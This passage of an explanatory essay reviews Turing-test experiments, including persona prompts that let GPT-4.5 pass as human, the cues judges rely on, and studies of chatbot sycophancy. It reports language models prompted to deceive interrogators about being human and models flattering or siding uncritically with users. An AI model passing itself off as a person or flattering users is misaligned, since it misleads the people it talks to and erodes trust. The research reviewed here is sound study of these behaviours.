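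A follow-up, *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025), drew interrogators and readers from the same population over the same period. Undergraduates played 616 two-party games against people, ELIZA and versions of GPT-4o with different prompts. Then 50 readers each judged 50 of the transcripts. The interrogators were right 64% of the time and the readers 60%, which was not a significant difference. Being able to ask questions seems to have helped less than the earlier experiment suggested, perhaps because interrogators didn't know which questions would help.

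The readers were paying attention, since they identified ELIZA as a machine 88% of the time. But they judged one version of GPT-4o to be human 84% of the time, compared with 73% for actual people. That version had instructions to write informally and make mistakes.

GPT-4o also served as a judge and was right only 49% of the time. Rathi and colleagues conclude that it is less sensitive than people to the difference between human and machine behaviour, but signal detection analysis suggests that it is not. This table shows d′ and c, calculated from the percentages in the paper.

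| Judge | Right overall | People judged human | Machines judged human | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrogators | 64% | 71% | 40% | 0.81 | −0.15 |
| Human readers | 60% | 73% | 47% | 0.69 | −0.27 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 92% | 75% | 0.73 | −1.04 |

GPT-4o's sensitivity is about the same as the human readers', but it is more biased toward answering "human". It gave that answer for 81% of the transcripts, when nearly two thirds of the witnesses were machines. A judge with that bias will often be wrong, even if it is sensitive to the differences between humans and machines. The estimate is rough, because it combines easy witnesses such as ELIZA with hard ones, and because z changes quickly for percentages as high as 92%. Still, an accuracy of 49% doesn't mean that GPT-4o was guessing. It might do considerably better with a higher threshold for answering "human".

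When GPT-4o did call a witness a machine, it was much more likely than the human judges to cite politeness or perfect grammar. Its verdicts often differed from theirs, so it did poorly by Watt's standard. But that standard is hard to apply, since human readers agreed with the original interrogator only 68% of the time.

### Can a model pass as one particular person?

In all these formats, a machine can succeed by seeming like a person, no matter who. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Personal Imitation Game, in which the machine has to seem like somebody the interrogator knows. The interrogator chats for up to ten minutes with two players who use false names. One is the target, a friend or colleague who behaves naturally, and the other impersonates the target. They discuss a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper.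 The rules forbid unrelated personal questions, so the interrogator can't identify the target by asking about last year's birthday present, for example.

Wellyanto and colleagues first ran the test with people only. Ten groups of three acquaintances played three rounds each, rotating roles, with a $10 prize in every round. Interrogators picked the right person in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not clearly better than guessing. People who said they knew each other well could not reliably tell a friend from another friend imitating them.

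The researchers then built a system to impersonate the paper's lead author. They gave it 434,085 messages from more than ten years of his conversations, a personality questionnaire, a description of his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. Before each reply, the software searched the messages for the 50 passages most similar to the current chat and sent them, with the other material, to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The reply appeared at a human typing speed.

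Twenty of the author's friends and colleagues played without being told that a machine was involved. In 10 rounds, the system took the author's place while a friend tried to impersonate him, and interrogators chose the system in 7. In another 20 rounds, the system played against the author himself, and interrogators chose the author in 13.

Neither result is distinguishable from chance. In the games against the author, interrogators' true accuracy could plausibly lie between 43% and 82%, or a d′ between about −0.25 and 1.3. At the low end, the system would be slightly more convincing than the author himself, and at the high end his friends could usually tell the two apart. The experiment also lacked a very weak impostor, like ELIZA, that any friend should catch. The author was answering two chats at once, which may have made him seem less like himself.

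These scores measure something different from a win rate in an ordinary Turing test, because the interrogators were trying to decide which player was their friend, not whether either was a machine. When researchers asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, 6 of the 20 said they had suspected it.

Some friends noticed that the system overdid the author's habits, using too many emojis and repeating "Yo bruh". Another friend had called a player incompetent and found it suspicious that he got no reply, because the real author "would've pushed back". Wellyanto and colleagues point out that they had instructed the model to stay on topic, which would have discouraged it from arguing. The mildness this friend noticed may therefore have come from the instructions rather than the model's training.

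## Do current chatbots pass, and how much depends on their instructions?

Several language models have passed the three-party test in short typed conversations, usually when given a detailed description of the sort of person to be. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a prompt describing a character to play, and interrogators picked it as the human in 73% of games. They picked it in only 36% of games when the prompt instructed it to convince the interrogator that it was human but didn't describe a character.

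These results first appeared as a preprint in 2025. The version published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026 adds a follow-up with longer games.

### The five-minute games

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, with an average age of about 21, then repeated the experiment with 158 people from Prolific, with an average age of about 39. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. Nobody learned after a round whether the verdict had been right.

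Each interrogator saw two chats side by side in what looked like an ordinary messaging app, and sent the first message in each. Messages could be up to 300 characters long. The software delayed the machine's replies according to their length, so that long answers didn't appear instantly. After five minutes, or sooner if they felt ready, interrogators said which witness was human, how confident they were, and why. A typical conversation had eight messages, so interrogators usually saw about four replies from each witness before deciding.

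GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B each played with both prompts, labelled "persona" and "basic" in the table. The older GPT-4o played only with the basic prompt, and ELIZA ran its usual script. The figures are win rates over 1,023 games.

| Machine | Prompt | Prolific | Undergraduates | Overall | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 76% | 69% | 73% | 254 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 65% | 45% | 56% | 247 |
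| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Basic | 47% | 26% | 38% | 123 |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 42% | 28% | 36% | 141 |
| ELIZA | None | 27% | 18% | 23% | 133 |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 25% | 17% | 21% | 125 |

Jones and Bergen kept their 2024 pass rule, under which a machine failed only if its win rate was significantly below 50%. With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa passed in both groups. GPT-4.5 also beat the real people significantly more than half the time in both groups, while LLaMa did so only on Prolific.

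With the basic prompt, both models clearly failed among the undergraduates. The Prolific results are less clear. Neither model's win rate there was significantly below 50%, but a machine can meet that standard by playing too few games. GPT-4.5 played 76 games on Prolific with the basic prompt, and its true win rate could plausibly be from 32% to 53%. If it had won 42% of 147 games, the number it played there with the persona prompt, it would have failed.

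With the basic prompt, which told it to pass as human, GPT-4.5 (a language model from 2025) did not do significantly better than ELIZA (a script from the 1960s) in either group. When the two groups are combined, GPT-4.5 has a modest advantage, 36% to 23%. The difference is probably real, since chance would produce one that large only about 3% of the time.

Every machine did worse against the undergraduates. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students had more in common with their human witnesses and could ask about campus lunch spots or the latest slang. Even so, the students picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human over a fellow student in more than two thirds of games.

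### Longer games and other formats

In the 15-minute follow-up, interrogators could not stop early, and conversations typically had 22 messages, nearly three times as many as before. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59%), only just significantly above 50%. LLaMa won 56% and ELIZA 17%.

LLaMa's results are the best evidence of whether the extra time helped interrogators, because it played on Prolific with the persona prompt both times. Its win rate fell from 65% to 56%, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Either fall could be due to chance, but together they suggest that more time helps a little. Interrogators still did not catch LLaMa reliably.

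The researchers didn't test GPT-5 with the basic prompt, so we can't tell from the follow-up whether it needs a persona as much as GPT-4.5 did.

A pass in typed conversation also may not carry over to speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of systems that converse aloud, human judges judged correctly about 73% of the time. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (2026), Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues compared 37 AI systems with people on six tasks, including conversation, captioning images and estimating colours, and found the gap narrowing.

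### What the persona prompt changed

Giunti and Garavaglia (2026), in *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1*, count 187 words in the persona prompt and 21 in the basic one. Those counts exclude background information that the models received with either prompt. It covered the rules of the game, the chat window, recent news, and things the human players would know, such as what Prolific was paying them or which psychology courses were running. So with the basic prompt, GPT-4.5 had information about its situation but no guidance on how a person would behave.

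The persona prompt instructed the model to act as a 19-year-old who was introverted, rather subdued and familiar with internet culture, but who didn't know much about the world. The model was also supposed to use slang and little punctuation, keep its replies very short, and not try hard to convince anyone.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an interrogator asks both versions of a chatbot about their weekend. With the basic prompt, it might reply, "It was lovely, thanks for asking! I went hiking with some friends and finally finished my book. How was yours?" With the persona prompt, it might reply, "not much tbh, slept". The second reply is less warm and less polite, but it is also shorter and more casually written. It doesn't ask a question back, and it mentions no hike or book that the interrogator could ask about next. An interrogator who finds the second reply more human could be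 responding to any of these differences.

The persona's success therefore doesn't show that being less agreeable makes a chatbot seem more human. Introversion is a different trait from disagreeableness, and a shy teenager can be warm, trusting and anxious to avoid a quarrel. A model with little knowledge will sometimes fail to answer a question, which makes it less compliant but no less friendly. Very short replies leave little room for thanks and praise, or for anything else that might give a machine away, since four six-word replies give the interrogator only 24 words to judge.

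Jones and Bergen chose this prompt after it did best in an exploratory study of five prompts and seven language models. That study compared whole prompts, so it can't show which lines helped. To find out whether agreeableness matters, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the character's age, knowledge, spelling and reply length the same.

Giunti and Garavaglia offer a possible explanation of why a short prompt can have such a large effect. A language model processes text using permanent numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. While reading a prompt, the model also computes temporary numbers, many of which it uses in the same way. A longer prompt produces more of them. By their calculation, a prompt of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) gives GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, about 944 million temporary parameters, equal to about half a percent of its permanent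 total.

A prompt changes how the model processes everything that follows, so it is less surprising that 166 extra words raised GPT-4.5's win rate by 33 percentage points on Prolific and 42 among the undergraduates. But this doesn't explain why these particular words helped. A prompt of the same length describing a courteous butler would produce about as many temporary parameters, and GPT-4.5 might well have done worse with it. Giunti and Garavaglia say that the Turing test results do not test their theory.

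### Does a model that needs instructions really pass?

One might object that the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen deserve some of the credit if GPT-4.5 passes only when they tell it how to behave. They reply that every AI system needs programming or instructions of some kind, including ELIZA, whose every response depends on rules a person wrote. A model without any prompt would fail for a trivial reason, such as admitting that it is an AI. Engineers could also train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt, and Jones and Bergen don't think that would change the conclusion.

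This reply works if the question is whether a machine can deceive people, since a fraudster can paste in a prompt as easily as a researcher can. But the researchers accept that the gap in results between the prompts shows a weakness in the models. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear human-like but may be less able "to figure out what it would take" to do so.

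Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a three-party test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2 in May 2026. They told the model about the experiment and asked it for a prompt that would make a language model a credible imitator. The model proposed a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who writes briefly, sometimes leaves sentences unfinished, forgets details and can be evasive or sarcastic. It also advised against several habits, including lists, very balanced arguments and "continual friendly validation". The result is a lot like the persona that Jones and Bergen had used.

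Segersven and Henttonen had predicted the model would fail, because models have less Finnish than English to learn from and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the formal written language. Each of the 36 participants questioned one human and the model for as long as they liked, while also answering another participant's questions. Their final verdicts were right in 17 games and wrong in 16. In the other three, the interrogator was too uncertain for the verdict to count.

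ChatGPT 5.2 passed by the researchers' own criterion, but the experiment was small and had no control such as ELIZA. If we leave out the three uncertain verdicts, the interrogators' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 68%. The researchers also added their own rule to the prompt, that each answer should be about as long as the human's. This stopped interrogators from using length as a clue, but it gave the model information about the other witness that GPT-4.5 never had.

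The Finnish test and the earlier tests with the basic prompt set different tasks, so their results don't contradict each other. Segersven and Henttonen asked their model to plan a character and then gave it the plan to follow, while GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt had to start talking straight away. GPT-4.5 might also have written itself a good persona if asked. ChatGPT 5.2 may have learned what works from published accounts of earlier Turing tests.

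The basic prompt is more relevant to whether a chatbot's ordinary manner gives it away. Even the results with that prompt probably overstate how often an ordinary assistant would pass, since GPT-4.5 was still trying to seem human.

### Could cheap tricks explain the wins?

Jones and Bergen concede that interrogators often based their decisions on a witness's writing style, which gives some support to the charge that models succeed through superficial tricks. But they argue that tricks alone can't be enough, because interrogators always compare the model with a real person. In the preprint, they wrote that the model had to seem more human than each person it was compared with. In the published version, they changed this to half of those people, which is more accurate because a 50% win rate requires only that.

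Even so, tricks could be enough to pass. Suppose the machine always writes casually, but only 30% of the human witnesses do. If interrogators choose whichever witness writes more casually, and toss a coin when there is no difference, the machine wins the 70% of games in which the person writes carefully and half of the rest, or 85% in total. If only half the interrogators judge this way, and the other half use a better cue and identify the human 60% of the time, the machine still wins about 63% of games. Competing with a real person doesn't prevent this, because that person may not know that casual writing wins votes.

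Some interrogators do seem to judge this way. In the Finnish test, they judged after every question as well as at the end, and in 23 of these judgements they took colloquial language as a sign of a human. Of the 23, 2 were right, 15 were wrong, and 6 were too uncertain to count. In most of these cases the colloquial answer came from ChatGPT 5.2.

Jones and Bergen's claim is better supported if it means only that a machine needs more than tricks. The model also mattered, since GPT-4.5 and LLaMa had the same persona prompt but win rates of 73% and 56%. The small model that Rahimov and colleagues tested had a persona prompt too, and interrogators still identified it in 71% of the more demanding games. A machine that can't keep up a sensible conversation won't pass just by typing in lower case. If it can keep up the conversation, superficial features may decide whether it beats the person.

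GPT-4.5 may also have won by fitting the judges' stereotype of a person rather than by closely resembling the real witnesses. Those witnesses were about 39 on average on Prolific, and GPT-4.5 won 76% of the games while pretending to be someone half that age. Jones and Bergen accept that the test measures how well a witness matches the judges' idea of a person. They chose the persona that had worked best on earlier judges, which favoured this kind of match, and did not check how closely it resembled real witnesses.

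They also mention that human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted nineteen-year-old who uses slang. This would be easy to test. If people following the persona prompt beat people who were being themselves, the persona would help both humans and machines win the game.

### Eugene Goostman and lowered expectations

Chatbots posed as young people well before GPT-4.5. In June 2014, at the Royal Society in London, 10 of 30 judges took Eugene Goostman for a human after five-minute typed conversations. Its developers presented it as a 13-year-old boy from Odesa who spoke English as a foreign language. One developer, Vladimir Veselov, said the boy's age made it reasonable for him not to know everything. No program ever passed at the annual Loebner Prize, where, as Jones and Bergen note, programs tried to fool a panel of experts from 1990 to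 2020.

Goostman's character gave judges reasons to excuse its mistakes. They could blame a misunderstood question on its English and a change of subject on its being a 13-year-old boy. ELIZA's role as a therapist had similarly excused it for knowing nothing. The persona in the 2025 experiment also lowers expectations, because a subdued teenager might well know little history and answer in four words.

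But excuses can't explain GPT-4.5's 73% win rate. An excuse only stops a weak answer from counting against the machine. At best, the interrogator then has no reason to prefer either witness, and the machine wins half the games. To win more than that, GPT-4.5 must have given many interrogators reason to think it was human, or the real person must have seemed like a machine. A human witness might have seemed like a machine just by writing in full, courteous sentences.

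## What do judges think gives a machine away, and are they right?

An interrogator who says that a witness was too polite to be human may have reached that verdict for another reason. The interrogator might have grown suspicious because the replies were long, and thought of politeness only when the experimenter asked for an explanation. Even if politeness did decide the verdict, the interrogator may be wrong to think that machines are politer than people.

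It therefore helps to distinguish cited, used and valid cues. A cited cue is a feature that judges mention when they explain a verdict, so researchers can identify it by asking them. A used cue is a feature that changes verdicts, whether or not judges mention it. Researchers can identify it by comparing verdicts on witnesses with and without the feature. A valid cue, or tell, is a feature that is more common in machines than in people, or the reverse. Researchers can identify it by counting how often each group shows it.

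### How much is a tell worth?

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. In its odds form, it gives the strength of a tell:

odds of a machine after seeing the feature = odds before × (share of machines that show it ÷ share of people who show it)

Suppose 30% of machines and 10% of people thank the interrogator effusively. The likelihood ratio is then 30% divided by 10%, or 3. In a two-party test where half the witnesses are machines, the odds that a witness is a machine start at 1 to 1. Effusive thanks raise them to 3 to 1, a 75% chance. But if only one witness in ten is a machine, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 3 to 9, a 25% chance, so the witness is still probably a person.

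The interrogator learns much less when a witness doesn't thank them effusively. In this example, 70% of machines and 90% of people give no effusive thanks, so in an evenly split test the chance that the witness is a machine falls only from 50% to 44%. An interrogator who calls every effusive witness a machine and everyone else a person will be right about 30% of the machines and 90% of the people, or 60% overall. Effusive thanks are three times as common in machines, but this method is only ten points better than guessing because most machines don't give them.

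Two tells together can be weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose thanks and effusive apologies are each three times as common in machines as in people. If the two occur independently among both machines and people, the odds that a witness who offers both is a machine are 9 to 1. But if the same witnesses always do both, the apology adds nothing and the odds stay at 3 to 1.

A persona prompt can even reverse a tell. If engineers instruct the machines to be curt, so that only 5% of them give effusive thanks, the likelihood ratio drops to one half, and such thanks become evidence of a person. An interrogator who still treats them as a sign of a machine will be right 47.5% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

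### Too polite and too rude

Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran a public two-party game online with volunteers recruited through social media. Interrogators could explain their verdicts, and the researchers sorted 709 of these explanations by hand. Linguistic style accounted for 35% and social or emotional qualities for 27%. Few explanations concerned knowledge or reasoning.

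The categories include many opposites. Interrogators found witnesses too formal or too informal, too verbose or too concise, too knowledgeable or too ignorant. Some witnesses had suspiciously perfect grammar, while others made mistakes that seemed fake. One category is "overly polite, helpful, or friendly", and another covers witnesses who were too rude or defensive.

Judges who find a machine too stiff and judges who find it too full of slang can both be right, if machines tend toward one extreme or the other and most people fall somewhere in between. Jones and Bergen concluded more cautiously that the right style is subtle and that no single style will convince every interrogator.

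Jones and Bergen mention excessive informality, forced affectations, repetitive sentences, a generic personality and unnatural replies among the most frequent reasons interrogators gave for deciding they were talking to a machine. Politeness does not seem to have been the main complaint, but the interrogators may not have met many polite machines, because the most successful prompt, which the researchers used more than any other, described someone "young and kind of sassy" who might flatter the interrogator a little or make fun of them.

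The category also combines several qualities, including being overly helpful, which is a matter of compliance, and being overly friendly, which is closer to agreeableness. Even with an exact count for the category, we wouldn't know which quality bothered interrogators.

Informality was a misleading cue in these games. Interrogators often cited slang or abbreviations as a reason for thinking a machine was human, but rarely cited them for real people. A plausible backstory was a better cue, since interrogators cited it often for people and seldom for machines.

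The 2023 study also tested a few prompts in versions that differed only in how many spelling and grammar errors they asked for. One GPT-4 prompt passed in 50% of games with some errors and in 35% with few. The 35% figure comes from only 57 games, but other prompts showed the same pattern, so errors probably made the model seem more human. The study did not run a similar experiment with politeness.

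In Jones and Bergen's 2024 two-party experiment, judges emphasized style even more. Linguistic style made up 43% of their reasons, social and emotional factors 24%, and knowledge and reasoning 10%. Informality was among the top reasons for both verdicts, with judges citing an informal tone for calling a witness human and excessive informality for calling one a machine.

### What went with correct verdicts?

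For the three-party experiment, Jones and Bergen classified the interrogators' questions and their reasons. A single game could fall into several categories. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in 50%. They asked directly whether a witness was human in 19% and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, so most witnesses never faced anything like the requests for a sonnet and a sum in Turing's paper.

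The most common reasons again concerned linguistic style (27%), followed by interactional dynamics, or how the exchange went (23%). One interrogator complained that a witness "kept avoiding questions", and another felt that one conversation had gone more smoothly. Many could report only a gut feeling.

Interrogators were most often right when they cited a witness's lack of knowledge or how it handled questions. One noticed, for example, that a witness always asked a question back. This could be a sign of a chatbot's agreeable manner, since returning a question is a common courtesy in small talk, or it could be a way to avoid answering, as it is for ELIZA. The category for how a witness handles questions doesn't separate the two.

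The most accurate interrogators typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override the model's instructions. Perhaps these tactics work because a compliant model tries to make sense of nonsense that a person would mock. But Jones and Bergen warn that skilled interrogators may simply have been more likely to use them. In the 2024 experiment, interrogators who accused the witness of being an AI were right 80% of the time, but many had probably made the accusation because they had already worked out the answer, so such figures can be misleading.

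A question that identifies machines well in one experiment may work poorly in a later one. In the 2024 games, interrogators who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time, but in the three-party games this was one of the least effective topics. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can easily imitate answers about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face because they were trained on a great deal of text about such experiences. The two experiments used different formats as well as different models, so we can't be sure that better models caused the change.

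### Why did anyone choose ELIZA?

The interrogators in the three-party test who thought ELIZA was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI were noticing how little it resembled a modern chatbot. In the 2023 game, ELIZA passed 22% of the time, more often than any version of GPT-3.5. Jones and Bergen note that ELIZA was neither verbose nor helpful, and that its noncommittal replies gave interrogators no factual errors to catch. Some interrogators also thought it performed too badly to be a current AI.

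These interrogators seem to have been comparing people with the chatbots they knew, forgetting that the machine could be of another kind. Suppose that 20% of people seem rude but only 2% of modern chatbots do. People would then seem rude ten times as often as modern chatbots. But if one machine in eight is ELIZA, and it seems rude in half of its conversations, then about 8% of all machines seem rude, and people seem rude only 2.5 times as often as machines. These figures are invented, except for ELIZA's share of the games, which is approximate. Rudeness would still be a valid sign of a person, but a much weaker one than the interrogator supposes.

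Most interrogators did catch ELIZA, so a rude manner was far from enough to make it seem human.

### Manners in a game with 1.5 million players

*Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) reports on an online game by AI21 Labs that attracted more than 1.5 million players in a month. Each player chatted for two minutes with a stranger or a bot, then guessed which it was. Messages were limited to 100 characters, and each side usually sent four or five. There was no separate interrogator, so when two people were paired, each was trying to judge the other.

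Players were right in 68% of games, correctly identifying 73% of people and 60% of bots. These figures imply that roughly three in five partners were human, so a player who always answered "human" would have been right about 60% of the time.

Many players assumed that a machine would be formal and polite, while people online could be rude. Some made provocative remarks to see whether their partner would lose its temper. AI21 Labs had prepared for this by giving the bots varied characters, such as a "witty and sassy" production worker from Rio de Janeiro who used slang and refused to answer factual questions. Some bots left the chat if a player sent an offensive message.

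The table shows how often players judged different partners to be human.

| Partner | Judged human |
|---|---|
| People overall | 73% |
| Overly polite people | 69% |
| Rude or vulgar people | 87% |
| Bots overall | 40% |
| Vulgar bots | 48% |

Being overly polite lowered people's chance of being judged human by about 4 percentage points, while being rude raised it by about 14. Vulgarity raised bots' chance by about 8 points.

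Manners alone may not explain these differences, because nobody assigned the players to be polite or rude. Someone who swears at a stranger may also type carelessly and use more slang. The figures don't show whether players were right to take rudeness as a sign of a human. That depends on how often the bots and the people were rude.

Polite players were more trusting judges. They recognized 81% of the people they met as human, but also mistook 48% of the bots for people, compared with 40% for players overall.

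Spelling and slang misled players too. In 26,000 conversations that included a comment about spelling, players caught only 55% of the bots. The bots had instructions to make mistakes, and Jannai and colleagues suspect that players noticed these and concluded that their partner was human. Questions about relationships or personal opinions made almost no difference, perhaps because the bots had made-up life stories ready.

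Asking for something a chatbot would normally refuse, such as offensive language, was more useful. Players who did this caught 65% of the bots, and their human partners recognized them as human 85% of the time. The request was therefore also evidence that the person making it was human.

Some people pretended to be bots by writing phrases such as "As an AI language model". Their partners still judged them human 75% of the time, slightly more often than average. Many partners probably took the phrases as a person making fun of chatbots rather than as evidence of a machine.

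### When warmth seemed human

Earlier judges had a different idea of how machines sound. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) asked 4,600 people to judge whether a person or a machine had written short personal profiles like those on Airbnb, dating sites and freelance job sites. Real users had written some of the profiles, and versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 had generated the rest. Participants couldn't question the writers. In the three main experiments, they were right 50% to 52% of the time.

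Participants cited tone in 24% of the explanations they gave for their judgements. They associated a warm, genuine tone with people and an impersonal, monotonous one with machines. This is the opposite of the complaint that chatbots are too nice. But the models had learned from real profiles to write like Airbnb hosts or people looking for a date, so participants weren't judging the assistant style.

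The study is especially useful because Jakesch and colleagues measured cited, used and valid cues separately. Besides examining participants' explanations, they used one statistical model to find which features predicted that participants would suspect AI, and another to find which predicted that AI had written the profile. Both models controlled for the other features in the text. The table gives some of the results, as changes in the odds when a profile has more of the feature.

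| Feature | Odds of being judged AI | Odds of being AI |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | +8% | +47% |
| Nonsense | +11% | +23% |
| Grammatical problems | +5% | −15% |
| Long words | +3% | −22% |
| Contractions | −5% | +13% |
| Swear words | −3% | No clear difference |
| Words about family | −9% | No clear difference |

Participants were right to be suspicious of nonsense and repetition, but they gave repetition too little weight. Grammatical problems, long words and contractions were each evidence for the opposite of what participants assumed. Swearing and talk of family made a profile seem more human, but neither was evidence of whether a human or a machine had written it.

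A rule that labelled a profile as AI whenever at least one of its two or three raters had found it nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8% of the time. The participants would therefore have done better to ignore every other cue. They agreed with one another more than chance would predict, and they shared some mistaken ideas.

Those mistakes can be exploited. Jakesch and colleagues trained software to predict which profiles people would judge human, then used it to choose among new AI-written profiles. Participants judged the chosen profiles human 66% of the time, compared with 52% for profiles written by people.

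As a remedy, Jakesch and colleagues proposed "AI accents", distinctive ways of writing that would let readers recognize a machine by intuition. The assistant style may already work a little like this. *Being too nice online is a dead giveaway for AI bots* (Edwards, 2025) describes a later study of social media replies in which software could detect AI text with 70% to 80% accuracy, and an overly friendly tone was the most persistent giveaway. Such an accent is only useful if readers know what it sounds like and nobody has told the machine to drop it.

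### Do knowledge and practice help?

People who know more about language models are not reliably better at spotting them. In the 2023 game they did better, mostly because people who knew nothing about the subject did worse than everybody else. Jones and Bergen found no such effect in 2024, and neither did Rathi and colleagues among people who read transcripts. In the three-party experiment, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots had a consistent effect on accuracy.

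The evidence on practice is also mixed. Interrogators in the 2023 game, who learned the witness's identity after every round, improved as they played more. Rathi and colleagues' readers each judged 50 transcripts without such feedback and didn't get significantly better. Feedback may explain the difference, although it didn't help when Jakesch and colleagues told some participants the right answer after every profile. Paying other participants a bonus for accuracy didn't help either.

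Those participants saw only 12 profiles each, which may have been too few to learn from. If they had instead met six machines and six people, with effusive thanks three times as common in the machines, as in the example above, they could have expected about two effusive machines and perhaps one effusive person. That is hardly enough to show that effusive thanks are a sign of a machine.

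## Do chatbots really talk more agreeably than people, and why?

When people ask for personal advice, chatbots are much nicer than human advisers. There is less evidence about other kinds of conversation, partly because many studies of agreeable chatbots don't measure how agreeable people are. Some of the difference probably comes from preference training, which can turn raters' slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency in the model.

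### Advice from chatbots and from people

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, collected 3,027 requests for advice on subjects such as romance, loneliness and exhaustion, which people had already answered. They put them to eight language models and had GPT-4o label every answer for four behaviours. On a sample of answers, GPT-4o's labels matched the majority view of three human annotators at least 83% of the time.

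| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reassures the person without criticism | 76% | 22% |
| Hedges or softens the advice | 87% | 20% |
| Suggests only coping or reflection, not a change in the situation | 53% | 17% |
| Accepts the assumptions in the question | 90% | 60% |

Cheng and colleagues call any of the four behaviours social sycophancy when it protects a person's self-image more than it should. But reassurance and softened advice can simply be warmth or politeness.

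In an exchange of advice, these behaviours would be good evidence of a chatbot. Models gave uncritical reassurance about 3.5 times as often as people. If half the advisers were machines, one reassuring answer would raise the chance that its writer was a machine from 50% to 78%. Accepting the questioner's assumptions is much weaker evidence, since most people did that too. A witness in a Turing test has less opportunity to show these behaviours, because an interrogator asking about everyday things such as lunch doesn't need reassurance.

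The human answers may also be blunter than ordinary conversation. People answering a stranger's question in writing don't have to keep a conversation going, and they might be gentler with someone who could reply at once.

Cheng and colleagues also used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the human verdict was that the writer was in the wrong, the models' replies still sided with the writer 42% of the time on average, ranging from 18% to 65% across models. One writer had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch in a park after finding no bins. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable", while the human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home.

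*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) raises a problem with such comparisons. Models and people often disagree about moral questions, so a model that excuses the writer may simply have different standards. To rule this out, researchers can give the model the same quarrel from each side. If it tells both parties they did nothing wrong, it is siding with whoever is asking.

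Klem and Peters (2026) used this method on four newer models in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. They also measured whether the models offered reassurance, softened criticism or accepted assumptions. They tested each model through its consumer app and through its API, which developers and researchers use. The table shows how often the models were socially sycophantic, with all the measures pooled.

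| Model | Consumer app | API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 82% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61% | 68% |

DeepSeek's result comes mostly from the two-sided quarrels, where it cleared both parties in 82% of cases through the API but only 43% through the app. Klem and Peters suggest that companies' apps include extra instructions that make the chatbot warmer, though their experiment couldn't identify the cause.

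Most people know chatbots from the apps, but an experimenter running a Turing test may use an API for the machine witness. For three of these four models, the witness would then be less agreeable than the chatbot the interrogator is used to, even before the experimenter gave it a persona.

Klem and Peters did not collect answers from people, so their percentages can't show how far these models exceed human levels. They do cite a 2026 paper in *Science* by Cheng's group, which found that models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did.

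### Cooperative, but not especially agreeable

An older study shows why it matters what researchers measure. Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Study finds ChatGPT’s latest bot behaves like humans, only better* describes 2024 research by the computer scientist Qiaozhu Mei, the economist Matthew Jackson and their colleagues. They gave two early versions of ChatGPT a personality questionnaire and had them play games from behavioural economics, in which players decide, for example, how to divide money or whether to inform on a partner in crime. They compared the results with those of more than 100,000 people from 50 countries.

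The newer version, based on GPT-4, often chose moves that benefited both players. When its choices differed from common human ones, they tended to be more generous and cooperative. Yet its agreeableness score on the questionnaire fell in the bottom third of human scores.

Jackson explained the apparent contradiction by describing a government official who says very politely, "sorry, I can't do that". The official has an agreeable manner but doesn't cooperate, whereas the chatbot was more likely to cooperate without an agreeable manner. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence about current chatbots. But a chatbot's choices in a game, its answers to a questionnaire and its manner in conversation can still differ, and an interrogator directly sees only the last.

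### Thanks and apologies in spoken conversation

*Human or Machine?* studied conversations closer to ordinary chat. Volunteers recorded spoken conversations, usually 20 to 60 seconds long, with nine systems that listen and talk. In an online game, 397 players then listened to these and other recordings and made 2,968 judgements about whether the second speaker was human. They judged the nine systems human between 7% and 31% of the time, and real people human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

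To find out why, the researchers had 36 graduate students rate the recordings on 18 features, including memory and breathing sounds. The systems did nearly as well as people on logic and on remembering what had been said. They did worse on emotional expression and on "mechanical persona," the researchers' term for habits such as affirming, apologizing and thanking too much. The paper's example is a reply to someone planning five days in Korea: "That's absolutely amazing—fantastic choice!"

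This evidence that machines are too nice is partly circular, because the researchers had told the raters in their guidelines that excessive agreement, thanks and apologies were machine-like. Three experts who knew which speakers were machines then reviewed the ratings and revised 29% of them, by about two points on a five-point scale. A count of how often each speaker apologized or gave thanks would have been better evidence.

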